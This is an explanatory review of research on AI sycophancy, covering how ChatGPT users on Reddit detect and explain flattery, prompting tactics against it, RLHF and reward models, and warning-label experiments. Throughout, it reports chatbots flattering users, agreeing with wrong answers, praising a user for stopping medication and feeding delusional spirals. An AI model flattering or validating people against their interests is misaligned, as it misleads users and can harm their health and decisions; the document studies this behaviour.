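In the dog experiments, people's beliefs about the learner's ability were mostly accurate. In two of the studies by Ho and colleagues, with 37 and 41 workers, each worker's judgements of the dog's ability correlated with its true ability at an average of 0.95 and 0.93. But the workers in the first study were wrong about their own influence. The dog's improvement was scripted, yet they all thought the dog was at least somewhat responsive to their feedback. An assistant's users could make the same mistake if a company happened to release a less flattering model soon after they complained about flattery.

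MacGlashan and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that researchers study how people's ideas of a learner differ from its actual policy. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that tries to detect and correct these differences. It has a second-order theory of mind, which here means a model of what the teacher thinks the learner knows.

The teacher had to get the learner to work out a rule for sorting cards into two bins. For example, red cards might go in the first bin, blue in the second and green in either, while the shape and number of the symbols made no difference. The teacher placed one card at a time, and the software replied with a statement about its current guess. The teacher ended the session when she thought the learner knew the rule.

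Callaghan and colleagues expected teachers to make two kinds of mistake. A teacher might keep placing red and blue cards, which fit the rule, and neglect the cards that would eliminate other explanations. She might also expect the learner's statements to be about the rule she had in mind. The learner compared her choices with those of simulated teachers, some of whom had these biases. If it detected that she was probably wrong about what it knew, it displayed a correction, such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", followed by another possibility it had not yet eliminated.

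The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30. Each person taught three learners, in varying orders. One learner had a second-order model, which represented the teacher's beliefs, and could issue corrections. The other two had no such model. They could also display two statements at once, but only about their own guesses. One did this whenever the second-order model would have issued a correction, and the other did it at random times.

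Measured against the best card available, people chose more informative cards after a correction than after two-part messages from either of the other learners. They also rated the correcting learner's feedback as more useful, with an average of 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. But they were no more confident that this learner understood them, and there was only weak evidence that they needed fewer cards to finish. Many said the three learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart.

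The study suggests that telling teachers what a learner has and hasn't understood can improve the data they give it, even if the teachers don't notice the difference. However, Callaghan and colleagues inferred the teachers' false beliefs from their card choices. The teachers also gave examples instead of ratings, so it is a guess that a similar correction would change how the two users in the illustration rate a balanced answer.

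## How ChatGPT users on Reddit explain flattery and what they do about it

ChatGPT's users see only its answers, and many have come up with their own explanations for why those answers are so flattering. Kazi Noshin, Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed and Sharifa Sultana collected such explanations from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that has 11.2 million members and no connection to OpenAI. Their paper, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, draws on 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments written by 54,014 people from July to December 2025.

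The researchers classed about 9.5% of the discussion as negative about sycophancy and 10.0% as positive. About 8.0% concerned custom prompts for reducing sycophancy, and 0.05% named RLHF as the cause. These percentages are very rough because of how they searched and counted.

### How the researchers found and counted the posts

Many people who complain about flattery don't know the word "sycophancy", so Noshin and colleagues needed other search terms. They used a program to pick out topics from 21 research papers, which gave them 1,541 words and phrases. They dropped the ones with digits and kept the 73 that a language-processing tool scored as close enough in meaning to "sycophancy".

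The 73 search terms include obvious choices, such as "flattery", "praise" and "agreeableness", but also "letter", "press", "preprint" and "conversation". On a forum about a chatbot, a search for "conversation" could return posts on almost any topic, and the researchers also collected the comments under each post they found.

For a thematic analysis, the researchers read posts and comments, set aside irrelevant ones, labelled the rest with 138 codes and grouped the codes into themes. The study's findings about explanations and tactics come from this analysis, which can show what kinds of things people say but not how common each one is. To estimate that, the researchers also counted posts and comments that contained words from certain lists. They used a published list of emotional words for positive and negative feeling, and wrote their own lists for the other themes.

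Counts based on word lists can be too high or too low. A sarcastic "Fantastic, another compliment" would probably count as positive. Irrelevant comments lower every share, while words with several meanings raise some. The similar figures for positive and negative feeling are therefore not evidence that users are evenly divided. The 0.05% for RLHF would be about 70 posts and comments if the base is the whole collection, but a list of technical terms will miss anyone who wrote that testers must have liked being agreed with. Noshin and colleagues describe the counts as estimates, not true prevalence.

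The people who post are also unusual. Reddit's users tend to be young, Western and comfortable with technology, as the researchers acknowledge, and people who have never noticed flattery have no reason to post about it. The researchers also reworded every comment they quoted to protect people's privacy, so the quotations convey users' ideas but not their exact words.

### How users decide that they are being flattered

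The easiest sign of flattery to spot is stock praise. Users complained of answers that began by calling their question beautiful or perfect, whatever the question was. Some saw the offers at the end of an answer ("Would you like me to...") as a way to keep them talking. Users who look for such phrases will notice open flattery but miss an answer that politely goes along with a mistake.

Other users test ChatGPT for flattery. One person who relied on it for a startup deliberately suggested weak business ideas, and it supported them anyway. Another pretended to be somebody else to see whether the answers would change. The job applicant who pasted in a friend's bad letter used the same method, which resembles what researchers do because the user already knows what a candid answer would be.

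Users also gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or checked ChatGPT's answers against books and search results. If Claude criticises a plan that ChatGPT praised, at least one of them is wrong about the plan, but the comparison alone doesn't show which, because Claude might just be harsher.

Comparisons between older and newer versions are even less reliable because they depend on memory. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May became overly agreeable. In April, however, OpenAI released and then withdrew the update that made GPT-4o notorious for flattery, though the user may have been thinking of an earlier version. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used an AI model to rate how much other models, released at different times, agreed with and flattered users. It found no substantial upward trend in either.

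A more careful test is to ask the same question with the opposite slant. Some users noticed that ChatGPT changed its position when they did this, and one reported contradictory answers about dental care, medicine and cars, which they attributed to a wish to agree. But the answers may also differ by chance. Lin distinguishes between the range of answers a model has learned to give and the particular answer a product draws from that range, so the same question can get different answers even when the wording doesn't change. To attribute the difference to flattery, a user would have to ask each version several times and check that the answers followed the slant.

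### What users think causes it

The explanation closest to the research is that human raters give higher marks to answers that support their opinions, so RLHF makes the assistant agreeable without anyone having planned it. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data partly supports this, although the preference for agreement is weak and uneven in some other datasets. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that when sycophancy increases after this kind of training, it is often unclear whether the cause is the reward model, the algorithm that trains against it, or both.

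Raters can also be AI models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model against an AI judge whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions downplayed those values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and values chosen at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. Still, users who blame human raters may be overlooking the instructions that companies give to automated ones.

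The Reddit posts can't show whether ordinary users, as opposed to paid raters, prefer to be agreed with, but an experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) bears on the question. In it, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same assistant, and 198 others got feedback from one of them on e-mails they had written. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and the other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In a separate test where a user backed a wrong answer and repeatedly challenged the assistant, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

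People nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They rated the sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary one. These users seem to have penalised candour without rewarding extra flattery, so training on ratings like these could make an assistant less candid but wouldn't necessarily make it more flattering. The ratings came from a survey after a conversation, and Naveed and Fain were comparing assistants, not testing whether people's theories about an assistant changed their ratings.

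A few Reddit users think flattery comes from the text that models first learn from, because people who write online value agreeableness over accuracy. They may be partly right, since Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. But one user was wrong to blame the training text alone, because reinforcement learning then made some kinds of sycophancy worse.

Many others believe that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, to keep people engaged, attract subscribers or avoid liability. One compared the flattery to the way social networks hold users' attention. Another cited a leaked system prompt as evidence. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message, and this one included instructions for GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe".

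The instruction that the Reddit user blamed was real. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, published the old prompt alongside its replacement, which told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". He later added that, according to OpenAI, the "vibe" instruction had not caused the problem, and that other observers had seen the instruction in the prompt long before.

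The broader claim about motives is harder to check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would weigh heavily, which suggests that short-term approval had counted for a lot. A company that selects for approval can end up with a flattering assistant even if nobody asked for one. It may also have a commercial reason to want approval, so someone can reasonably believe both the explanation about raters and the one about engagement.

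Suspicion about hidden instructions is common beyond Reddit. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, surveyed 109 people about system prompts. About 43% already knew that they existed, 45% had suspected it and 12% had been unaware. The 45% may be too high, because people can easily say they suspected something after a survey describes it to them. About 84% saw risks in system prompts. When people divided 100 points among ten possible risks, they gave the most to biased worldviews (16.4 points on average). Some participants wrote that companies might use the prompts to serve their own interests.

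The survey had no questions about flattery, so it doesn't show how many people blame system prompts for it. But it does suggest why the business explanation comes easily to people. Neumann and colleagues also note that a company can change a system prompt at any time without retraining the model, and that users may mistake the effects for a feature of the model itself. If ChatGPT suddenly stops flattering users, they can't tell whether OpenAI has trained a new model or edited a paragraph of instructions. In the survey, 89% of participants wanted to see something of the prompts in at least some situations and 79% wanted some influence over them, but only 8% wanted to edit them freely.

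Some Reddit users blame the user instead. They describe ChatGPT as a mirror that reflects a person's tone and opinions. Fairly good evidence supports a version of this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited inappropriate agreement, and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message increased such agreement by about 7 percentage points. But the models were not only reflecting the user, because agreement also rose when they first read a conversation with a different person. A long analytical text with nothing personal in it slightly reduced agreement. The tests used invented people and fixed messages, so the effect could be larger or smaller in real chats.

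The remaining explanation is that users shape ChatGPT together. One person wrote that everybody's interactions change how it behaves, and that their own taste for affirmation was why other people were getting irritatingly sycophantic answers. This is roughly right about the direction of influence, because OpenAI can train later models on conversations and ratings, but wrong about the speed. As Lin points out, the model's weights don't change during a chat, so a user who enjoys praise doesn't make ChatGPT more flattering for a stranger the next day.

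The mistake is easy to make, though. If ChatGPT saves the job applicant's request for fewer compliments in its memory, it may flatter her less in her next chat, and she may conclude that she has taught it something, even though her friend's ChatGPT is as flattering as before.

### From an explanation to a response

These explanations could lead users to react to flattery in different ways. Someone who thinks that ratings make assistants agreeable has a reason to press thumbs-down on a flattering answer. Someone who thinks that OpenAI wants engagement might cancel their subscription, and someone who thinks that ChatGPT mirrors its users might leave their opinions out of their prompts.

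Noshin and colleagues did not match people's explanations with their behaviour, so we can't say how often people follow this logic, but a few of the comments include both an explanation and a response. One user asks for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of asking whether a banana could have made them ill, so that ChatGPT can't predict what they want to hear. Another calls the flattery manipulative and has stopped using AI for company or recommendations. A third had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT had praised it, but lost all motivation and abandoned it after coming to believe that the people-pleasing was intentional.

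Custom instructions are the most common response to flattery the researchers counted. ChatGPT lets users save instructions that apply to every conversation, and people used these to ask it to challenge faulty reasoning or correct factual errors. Some users also had theories about wording. One compared ChatGPT to a toddler that hears "don't do X" as "X", and recommended telling it what to do instead. Another said that changing "You are" to "Be" in the instructions made ChatGPT sound like Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Another user set up a mode in which ChatGPT answers "2" when asked for 1+1 and adds nothing else, and some had ChatGPT write its own instructions against flattery. These accounts are users' impressions and don't establish how well the prompts work.

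The 8% figure probably includes people who wanted something other than criticism. Noshin and colleagues cite, for example, a user who took detailed notes at counselling sessions, gave them to ChatGPT and told it to imitate their therapist. The user reported that the result was surprisingly precise and good for support.

Other people put up with the flattery or leave. One user has learned to skip past the compliments to where the content starts. Some moved to other assistants, such as xAI's Grok, and some kept ChatGPT for practical tasks but stopped talking to it about anything personal. People also combine these responses. The startup owner who tested ChatGPT with bad ideas also saved instructions that make it push back, then switched to Grok and praised it, according to other passages in the paper with the same user number.

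A company could see most of this behaviour in some form, but the skipping leaves no trace. Pressing thumbs-down is not among the responses in the paper, nor was it among the coping strategies of the graduate students whom Viana and colleagues interviewed. Reddit users may still press it. None of the 73 search terms was about rating or feedback, and a Reddit post doesn't show which buttons its author presses in ChatGPT. The study has no data on ratings, so it can't show whether people with any of these theories rate answers differently from everyone else.

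### People who want the validation

Many users don't want ChatGPT to stop flattering them. In the posts that Noshin and colleagues read, people who valued its affirming style were often dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse, get through a mental health crisis or calm down during an autistic meltdown, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Others defended it on principle, including one who compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the accepting attitude that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy. A commenter who said they worked in mental health pointed out that besides telling people they were wonderful, GPT-4o told them it had taken courage to ask for help.

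That remark may not be sycophantic. If what the user did took courage, the praise is accurate, and the remark could be good advice for someone about to give up. The word lists can't distinguish this warmth from empty flattery, and users don't always do so either.

*I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who use chatbots for health and relationship advice, found a similar division. Some participants called chatbots "pandering" or "too pro-me". Others valued having their feelings validated, often because they had no comparable support from other people. One participant would turn to a chatbot because seeking affirmation about being a trans man could be long and disheartening, and could involve transphobia even within the LGBTQ community. Someone in that position may have no candid friend, or anybody else, to turn to instead of an overly agreeable chatbot.

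The same quality can do serious harm. One Reddit user with health anxiety described asking ChatGPT for figures about illnesses, which it supplied without question, and this kept the anxiety going. Others compared their reliance on its approval to an addiction. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages. The logs came from cases that had gone badly wrong, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary chats, but it shows how far unchecked validation can go. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should match an assistant's agreeableness to the situation instead of trying to remove sycophancy everywhere.

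This disagreement is a problem for a company that trains on user reactions, even if everyone rates honestly. Two users can understand equally well that an assistant tends to validate them, yet one wants less validation and the other wants more. The company therefore can't predict how a user will rate flattery just from knowing that they noticed it.

### Whether people see intent behind flattery

The Reddit posts come from people who already had something to say about flattery. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, recruited without any mention of manipulation. Each participant read eleven scenarios, each with two possible answers from an assistant, one written to be manipulative and one neutral. Participants weren't told this. The researchers asked them whether either answer felt manipulative or deceptive, which one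 they preferred, and who was responsible.

In the flattery scenario, the manipulative answer gave a very generous estimate of the user's IQ. Only 17 of the 34 participants saw it as manipulative, whereas 31 objected to an answer that slipped in product recommendations. Some took the compliments as ordinary politeness. One, who rated her understanding of AI at 1 out of 5, said she would assume the AI was right and that she was in the top 1–2%. The interviewer had just asked about manipulation, so even fewer people would probably notice the flattery in everyday use.

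People who noticed flattery tended to resist it when they thought an answer was deceptive or worked against what they wanted. One participant explained an assistant's constant agreement as "echoing your view so you stay engaged", which is also the Reddit users' business theory. People who resisted talked about checking other sources or telling the assistant to leave out the flattery, though some felt that their only real option was to stop using the assistant. Others also saw the behaviour as manipulation but didn't mind it. One described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Another didn't entirely believe the IQ estimate but still liked getting a number.

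New information could also change how a participant reacted. In another scenario, an assistant praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found the praise heart-warming, but felt deceived after comparing it with the neutral answer, which advised talking to a doctor.

Participants disagreed about whose intent was behind the assistant's behaviour. When an assistant posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. In the flattery scenario, 6 blamed the user for being too trusting. Some spoke of the model as trying to persuade them, others insisted that it was only predicting text, and a third group said that it had no inner life but still described it as caring or disappointed. Shi and colleagues suggest that people who credit the model with intentions may lower their guard, as they would with a person, while those who see only text prediction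 may miss subtle manipulation. They give no counts to support this, and it is somewhat at odds with their own interviews, in which people who saw a motive usually became more distrustful. The effect may depend on whether people attribute the motive to a friendly chatbot or to a company.

The participants' preferences are the study's closest equivalent to training data, since raters also choose the better of two answers to train a reward model. Of the 25 people who recognised the flattery as manipulative, 8 still preferred the flattering answer, compared with 1 of 31 for the product recommendations. The 25 doesn't match the 17 who noticed the flattery, and the paper's other totals for recognition are also inconsistent. The 25 may include people who saw the manipulation only after the interviewer explained it.

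The sample is so small that the true share could easily be a sixth or a half. The participants also knew they were being interviewed, not training a model. But if they had been raters, those eight choices would have trained a reward model to score flattery higher, just as the choices of people who believed the compliments would.

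## Changed prompts: what they do to the answers and to the conversation logs

Some of the Reddit users who disliked ChatGPT's flattery kept their opinions out of their prompts or told it to be critical, but they could judge only from their own impressions whether this helped. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained people to use tactics like these and measured the effect on the assistant's advice. After the training, the assistant copied people's mistakes less exactly but still repeated many of them.

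### An experiment with survival puzzles

The researchers recruited 60 people with little experience of chatbots and gave them puzzles that involved ranking items by their usefulness for surviving an emergency. For each puzzle, participants ranked the items on their own, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. They did two puzzles, watched two training videos and then did two more puzzles.

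Everyone first watched a video that introduced AI literacy and warned that assistants tend to be sycophantic. In a second video, 28 people got five general tips for writing clear, well-structured prompts. The other 32 learned more about how assistants agree with users and got five tactics against it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. Since both groups heard the warning, the experiment compares two kinds of training and doesn't isolate the effect of suspecting flattery.

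Koyuturk and colleagues scored each ranking by how well its top six items matched an expert ranking. In the standard version of their measure, NDCG@6, an item in position i has a weight of 1 / log₂(i + 1), so a good item counts twice as much in first place as in third. They scored the assistant's recommendations the same way.

People whose first rankings were worse got worse advice. The first rankings contained 2.2 wrong items on average, and each extra wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the assistant's recommendations.

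After participants were trained against sycophancy, GPT-4o was less likely to copy their ranking mistakes, such as putting a compass third when the user had wrongly put it there. The odds of its repeating a wrong item in the same position were about three quarters lower than in the group given general tips (95% confidence interval 27% to 91%). There was no significant change in how often users' wrong items appeared anywhere in the assistant's list, but that estimate is very imprecise, and the training could have halved the odds or more than doubled them. Participants' final rankings did not detectably improve either. Koyuturk and colleagues write in their abstract that the training significantly improved the AI's advice, but their evidence for this is the reduced mirroring, not higher scores for the advice.

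They also point out that a model may repeat a user's items even if it has no tendency to please, because words already in a conversation become more likely to recur. If so, a user who blames flattery and asks for candour is using the wrong remedy, and would do better to leave the list out of the prompt. The training covered both tactics, and the researchers have not yet analysed which people used.

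### What companies advise, and whether it works

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that they can shape its behaviour with custom instructions. In a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) suggests setting terms within the conversation, for instance by writing "Push back if my assumptions are wrong". Users said how they wanted Claude to interact with them in only 30% of the 9,830 conversations Anthropic analysed from one week. That figure covers all such instructions, so requests for pushback are probably much rarer.

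On another page, Anthropic explains that it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back, but found that this could feel excessive to users, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. When it had both models continue old conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. If no default suits everyone, it makes sense to let people ask for more criticism.

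In *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recommends asking whether something is true instead of saying that you believe it. The advice comes from a paper of the same name by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026). They wrote 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and had a model turn each one into ten statements. They put these to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two AI graders scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

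Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to statements scored higher by about 24% of the scale. Among statements, models were most sycophantic towards "I am convinced", less towards "I believe", and least towards a plain statement. Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the scoring, since the graders were looking for things like excessive agreement, and a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. That doesn't matter to a user who wants an answer that her own view hasn't slanted. But a lower score doesn't show that the answer is more accurate, and the researchers deliberately chose topics with no clear right answer.

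Dubois and colleagues then compared ways to reduce sycophancy when users make statements. In their statistical model, where a lower number means less sycophancy, statements scored 1.13 with no intervention. Telling the assistant not to be sycophantic lowered the score to 0.51, and telling it to rephrase the statement as a question before answering lowered it to 0.16. The best result, −0.55, came from having a separate model do the rephrasing, so that the assistant received only the question. Rephrasing helped even when the user's original statement was still in the conversation, which suggests that users don't have to hide their opinions completely to get a less sycophantic answer.

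Putting an opinion in the third person helped less. When the models first changed "I believe" to "the user believes", the estimate fell only from 1.42 to 1.19, while with the plain instruction not to be sycophantic it was 0.73. An earlier paper, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), also compared the two phrasings, and Dubois and colleagues cite it as evidence that models agree more with first-person opinions. It also reports that stating an opinion made a difference but claiming to be an expert made almost none.

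Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested nine smaller, openly available models with eight versions of each prompt. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the answers more sycophantic, and explicit requests for independent judgement tended to make them less so. The study also scored how much each model's behaviour depended on wording, using the share of prompt pairs in which one answer was sycophantic and the other was not. A model that is sycophantic under all eight versions therefore scores zero. Some models came close to this on personal advice, where most wordings got high levels of validation, so rewording a prompt is not a dependable fix.

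These tests put the instruction in the prompt rather than in a saved setting. But saved instructions probably reduce flattery too, since Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant, which worked from standing instructions, was much better at resisting a user's wrong answer.

### How prompts changed between 2023 and 2025

Rewording a prompt also changes what the company's logs contain. The company can't easily tell from chats alone which users suspect flattery, but it can tell from the logs whether users in general have changed how they address an assistant.

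In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Someone who would once have written "translate this to English" might now write only "to English", or paste in an essay with no instructions. The share of requests with politeness markers also fell, from 16.2% to 10.9%.

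Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have come to rely on the assistant to work out what they want. This would be a folk theory about the assistant's competence, not about whether it flatters. Relying on the assistant in this way might even leave people more exposed to flattery. For example, a job applicant who pastes in her cover letter without asking for criticism leaves the assistant to guess whether she wants criticism or praise.

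There are other explanations for the change. Many more people used ChatGPT in 2025, and nobody followed the same users over time, so the change may come from newcomers who write differently. The 2025 sample also contained more messages from the middle of conversations, where a short prompt like "try again" is enough. Among opening prompts, the shift was 12.2 points, with a range of about 4 to 20 by a rough calculation from the sample sizes. People may also choose to share unusual chats. Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trend in a preliminary sample from r/ChatGPT, where people swap prompting techniques. Users who think hard about how assistants work may be writing longer prompts while everyone else writes shorter ones.

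*Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025) provides more direct evidence that expectations affect prompts. Its 450 participants said what they expected from ChatGPT, then each discussed an assigned decision with it. Frequent users of virtual assistants tended to write commands, while experienced search engine users wrote structured queries and seldom changed them. When ChatGPT failed to meet their expectations, participants wrote more detailed prompts. The researchers didn't randomly assign expectations, so people's habits might explain both what they expected and how they wrote. Still, the study is another reason to think that the wording of a log depends partly on what the user believed beforehand.

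### Why complaints make difficult training data

When a prompt doesn't get the right answer, the user's next message often contains implicit feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines this feedback in two public collections of chats. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations. They counted praise as positive feedback. They counted a message as negative feedback if it reworded the request, pointed out a mistake (with or without a correction) or asked for something that was missing.

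More than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. Feedback started earlier in WildChat, where 30 of 34 second messages contained some, than in LMSYS, where 43 of 74 did. The definition of feedback is broad enough that a user who asks for a y-axis label on a chart counts as giving negative feedback, even if she is happy with the chart and is simply continuing the task.

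In the examples they read, Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A company that rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some answers the model should not have given.

Large-scale training needs automatic labels, and these were poor. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback really were feedback, and it found just 36% of the feedback there was. Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on 20,000 conversations at a time. In most versions, they had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for the small model to imitate. These are the results for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat:

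| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original answers, labelled by praise or complaint | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that used the complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 |

MT-Bench has 80 short, hand-written questions, while WildBench has longer and more complicated requests from real users. Training on answers that took the complaints into account gave the best result on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. The other model, Mistral-7B, improved on WildBench with every kind of new answer, but much less with answers that used complaints (31.8) than with answers to random prompts (56.2).

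Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at what users haven't said. This may help with short questions but hurt when a long prompt already spells everything out. Another of their tests, on LMSYS chats, supports this. They used a reward model to compare answers that drew on a user's complaint with fresh answers to the original request. The reward model scored the complaint-based answer higher 19% of the time when it was given only the original request, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. The complaints had evidently added new requirements, and answers that met them scored worse against the original request alone. If users are leaving more of their requests unstated, more of what they want will appear only in these follow-ups.

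A company can also learn from chats without treating complaints as scores. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude, and in 25% of those about relationships. It then created artificial training data based on the situations in which this tended to happen. Claude Opus 4.7, trained on this data, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations. Other differences between the two models may explain part of the drop, but this is a documented case of patterns in users' chats shaping a later model.

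### A user who hides her opinion

None of these studies tracked what happens when a disguised prompt is used in training, so the rest of this example is inference, with invented people and numbers. A woman has nearly decided to leave her job and open a bakery. She thinks assistants agree with whatever people want, so she doesn't mention her plan. She asks for the strongest reasons for and against leaving a salaried job to open a bakery with eight months of savings. She gets a balanced answer, reads it and closes the chat.

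If the company had shown her two answers and she had picked one, the log would help to show what makes an answer to a neutral question useful. But it would not show how she feels about agreement. Suppose a reward model scores answers like this:

r = q + w × m

Here q is how useful the answer is, and m is 1 if the answer agrees with an opinion in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w is what training has to work out: how much users like agreement for its own sake. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that she picks answer A over answer B depends on

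r(A) − r(B) = q(A) − q(B) + w × (m(A) − m(B))

Her prompt contains no opinion, so m is 0 for both answers and the last term disappears. Her choice therefore has no effect on w. The analysis by Sharma and colleagues also depends on stated opinions, since nobody can tell whether an answer matches a user's views if the prompt gives no hint of them.

The company therefore has to estimate w from users who state their opinions, and they may be the ones who don't suspect flattery. Suppose half of users are unsuspecting and choose the more agreeable of two equally useful answers 60% of the time. The other half are wary and would choose it 30% of the time if they stated their opinions. If everyone stated their opinions, the agreeable answer would win 45% of comparisons, and w would be about −0.2. If the wary users hide theirs, the agreeable answer wins 60% of the comparisons in which an opinion is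 stated, and w is about +0.4. The wary users get more candid answers by hiding their opinions, but the next model learns to agree more with everyone who states one.

The effect could be much smaller in a real reward model, which has no separate w and may apply what it learns from neutral questions to prompts that contain opinions. The effect would also disappear if wary and unsuspecting users liked agreement equally.

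Her tactic could also distort the company's measurements. Suppose an assistant flatters users in 20% of chats where they state an opinion and never in other chats. If all users state their opinions at first and half later start hiding them, the measured rate of flattery falls from 20% to 10%, even though the model hasn't changed.

She would leave more evidence if she first told the assistant her plan, got an enthusiastic answer and then asked the neutral question in the same chat. A developer could compare the two answers and see that her opinion had changed the advice. But an automatic labeller might record only that she had rephrased her request, which people also do when an answer is unclear or too long. If she wrote "you're just agreeing with me", the log would show why she had rephrased it. So would a saved instruction to criticise her plans, if the company kept it with the chat. Anthropic's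 policy on training data covers saved preferences.

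## Warning labels: telling people that an assistant flatters changes their opinion of it more than its influence

The woman with the bakery plan hid her opinion because she already thought that assistants agree with whatever people want. A label could give everyone the same idea, and some American legislators have proposed labels for chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested three such labels. People warned that their chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less. The researchers found no clear sign that the chatbot influenced them less, but the evidence that its influence stayed the same is weaker than the title suggests.

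### Three labels on the same flattering chatbot

The researchers recruited 2,800 people online and analysed data from 2,610. Each participant recalled a real dispute, such as one about leaving somebody out or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Everyone talked to a sycophantic assistant, and only the banner above the chat differed.

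A control group saw no banner. The Basic label stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The Sycophancy label included the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The Impact label had the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

After the chat, participants rated how much they trusted the chatbot, how objective and how good its answers were, how understood it made them feel and how likely they were to use it again. To measure the chatbot's influence, the researchers also asked participants how much they thought they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

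The Basic label made no detectable difference to people's opinions of the chatbot. The other two labels lowered several of those opinions by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations (Cohen's d). These effects are small. With a d of 0.15, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the lower-scoring group about 54% of the time.

Moral trust, or trust in the chatbot's integrity, fell the most, by 0.18 with the Sycophancy label and 0.16 with the Impact label. Trust in its competence and belief in its objectivity each fell by 0.11 with both labels. People also thought they were less likely to use it again, and those who saw the Impact label rated the quality of its answers 0.14 lower. The Sycophancy label's effects on competence and objectivity had p-values of 0.049 and 0.035, so they might not be significant after correcting for the number of outcomes. Neither label made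 people feel less understood, validated or cared for.

### How the researchers tested for no effect

Ibrahim and colleagues predicted that the labels would not reduce the chatbot's influence. A statistically non-significant result would not be enough to support this prediction, because the study might be too small to detect an effect. They therefore decided in advance that a benefit smaller than d = 0.15 would be too small to matter. They would count the result as support for their prediction if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was below 0.15, and conclude that the label had worked if the whole interval was above zero. Any other result would be inconclusive.

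In this table, a positive number means that the label reduced the chatbot's influence:

| Outcome | Label | Benefit (d) | 95% interval | Upper end below 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling less in the right | Basic | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | Borderline |
| Feeling less in the right | Sycophancy | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | No |
| Feeling less in the right | Impact | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | No |
| Intending to repair the relationship | Basic | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | Yes |
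| Intending to repair the relationship | Sycophancy | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | No |
| Intending to repair the relationship | Impact | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | Yes |

None of the labels clearly worked, but only two of the six results clearly pass the researchers' own test for no meaningful effect. Both results for the Sycophancy label are inconclusive.

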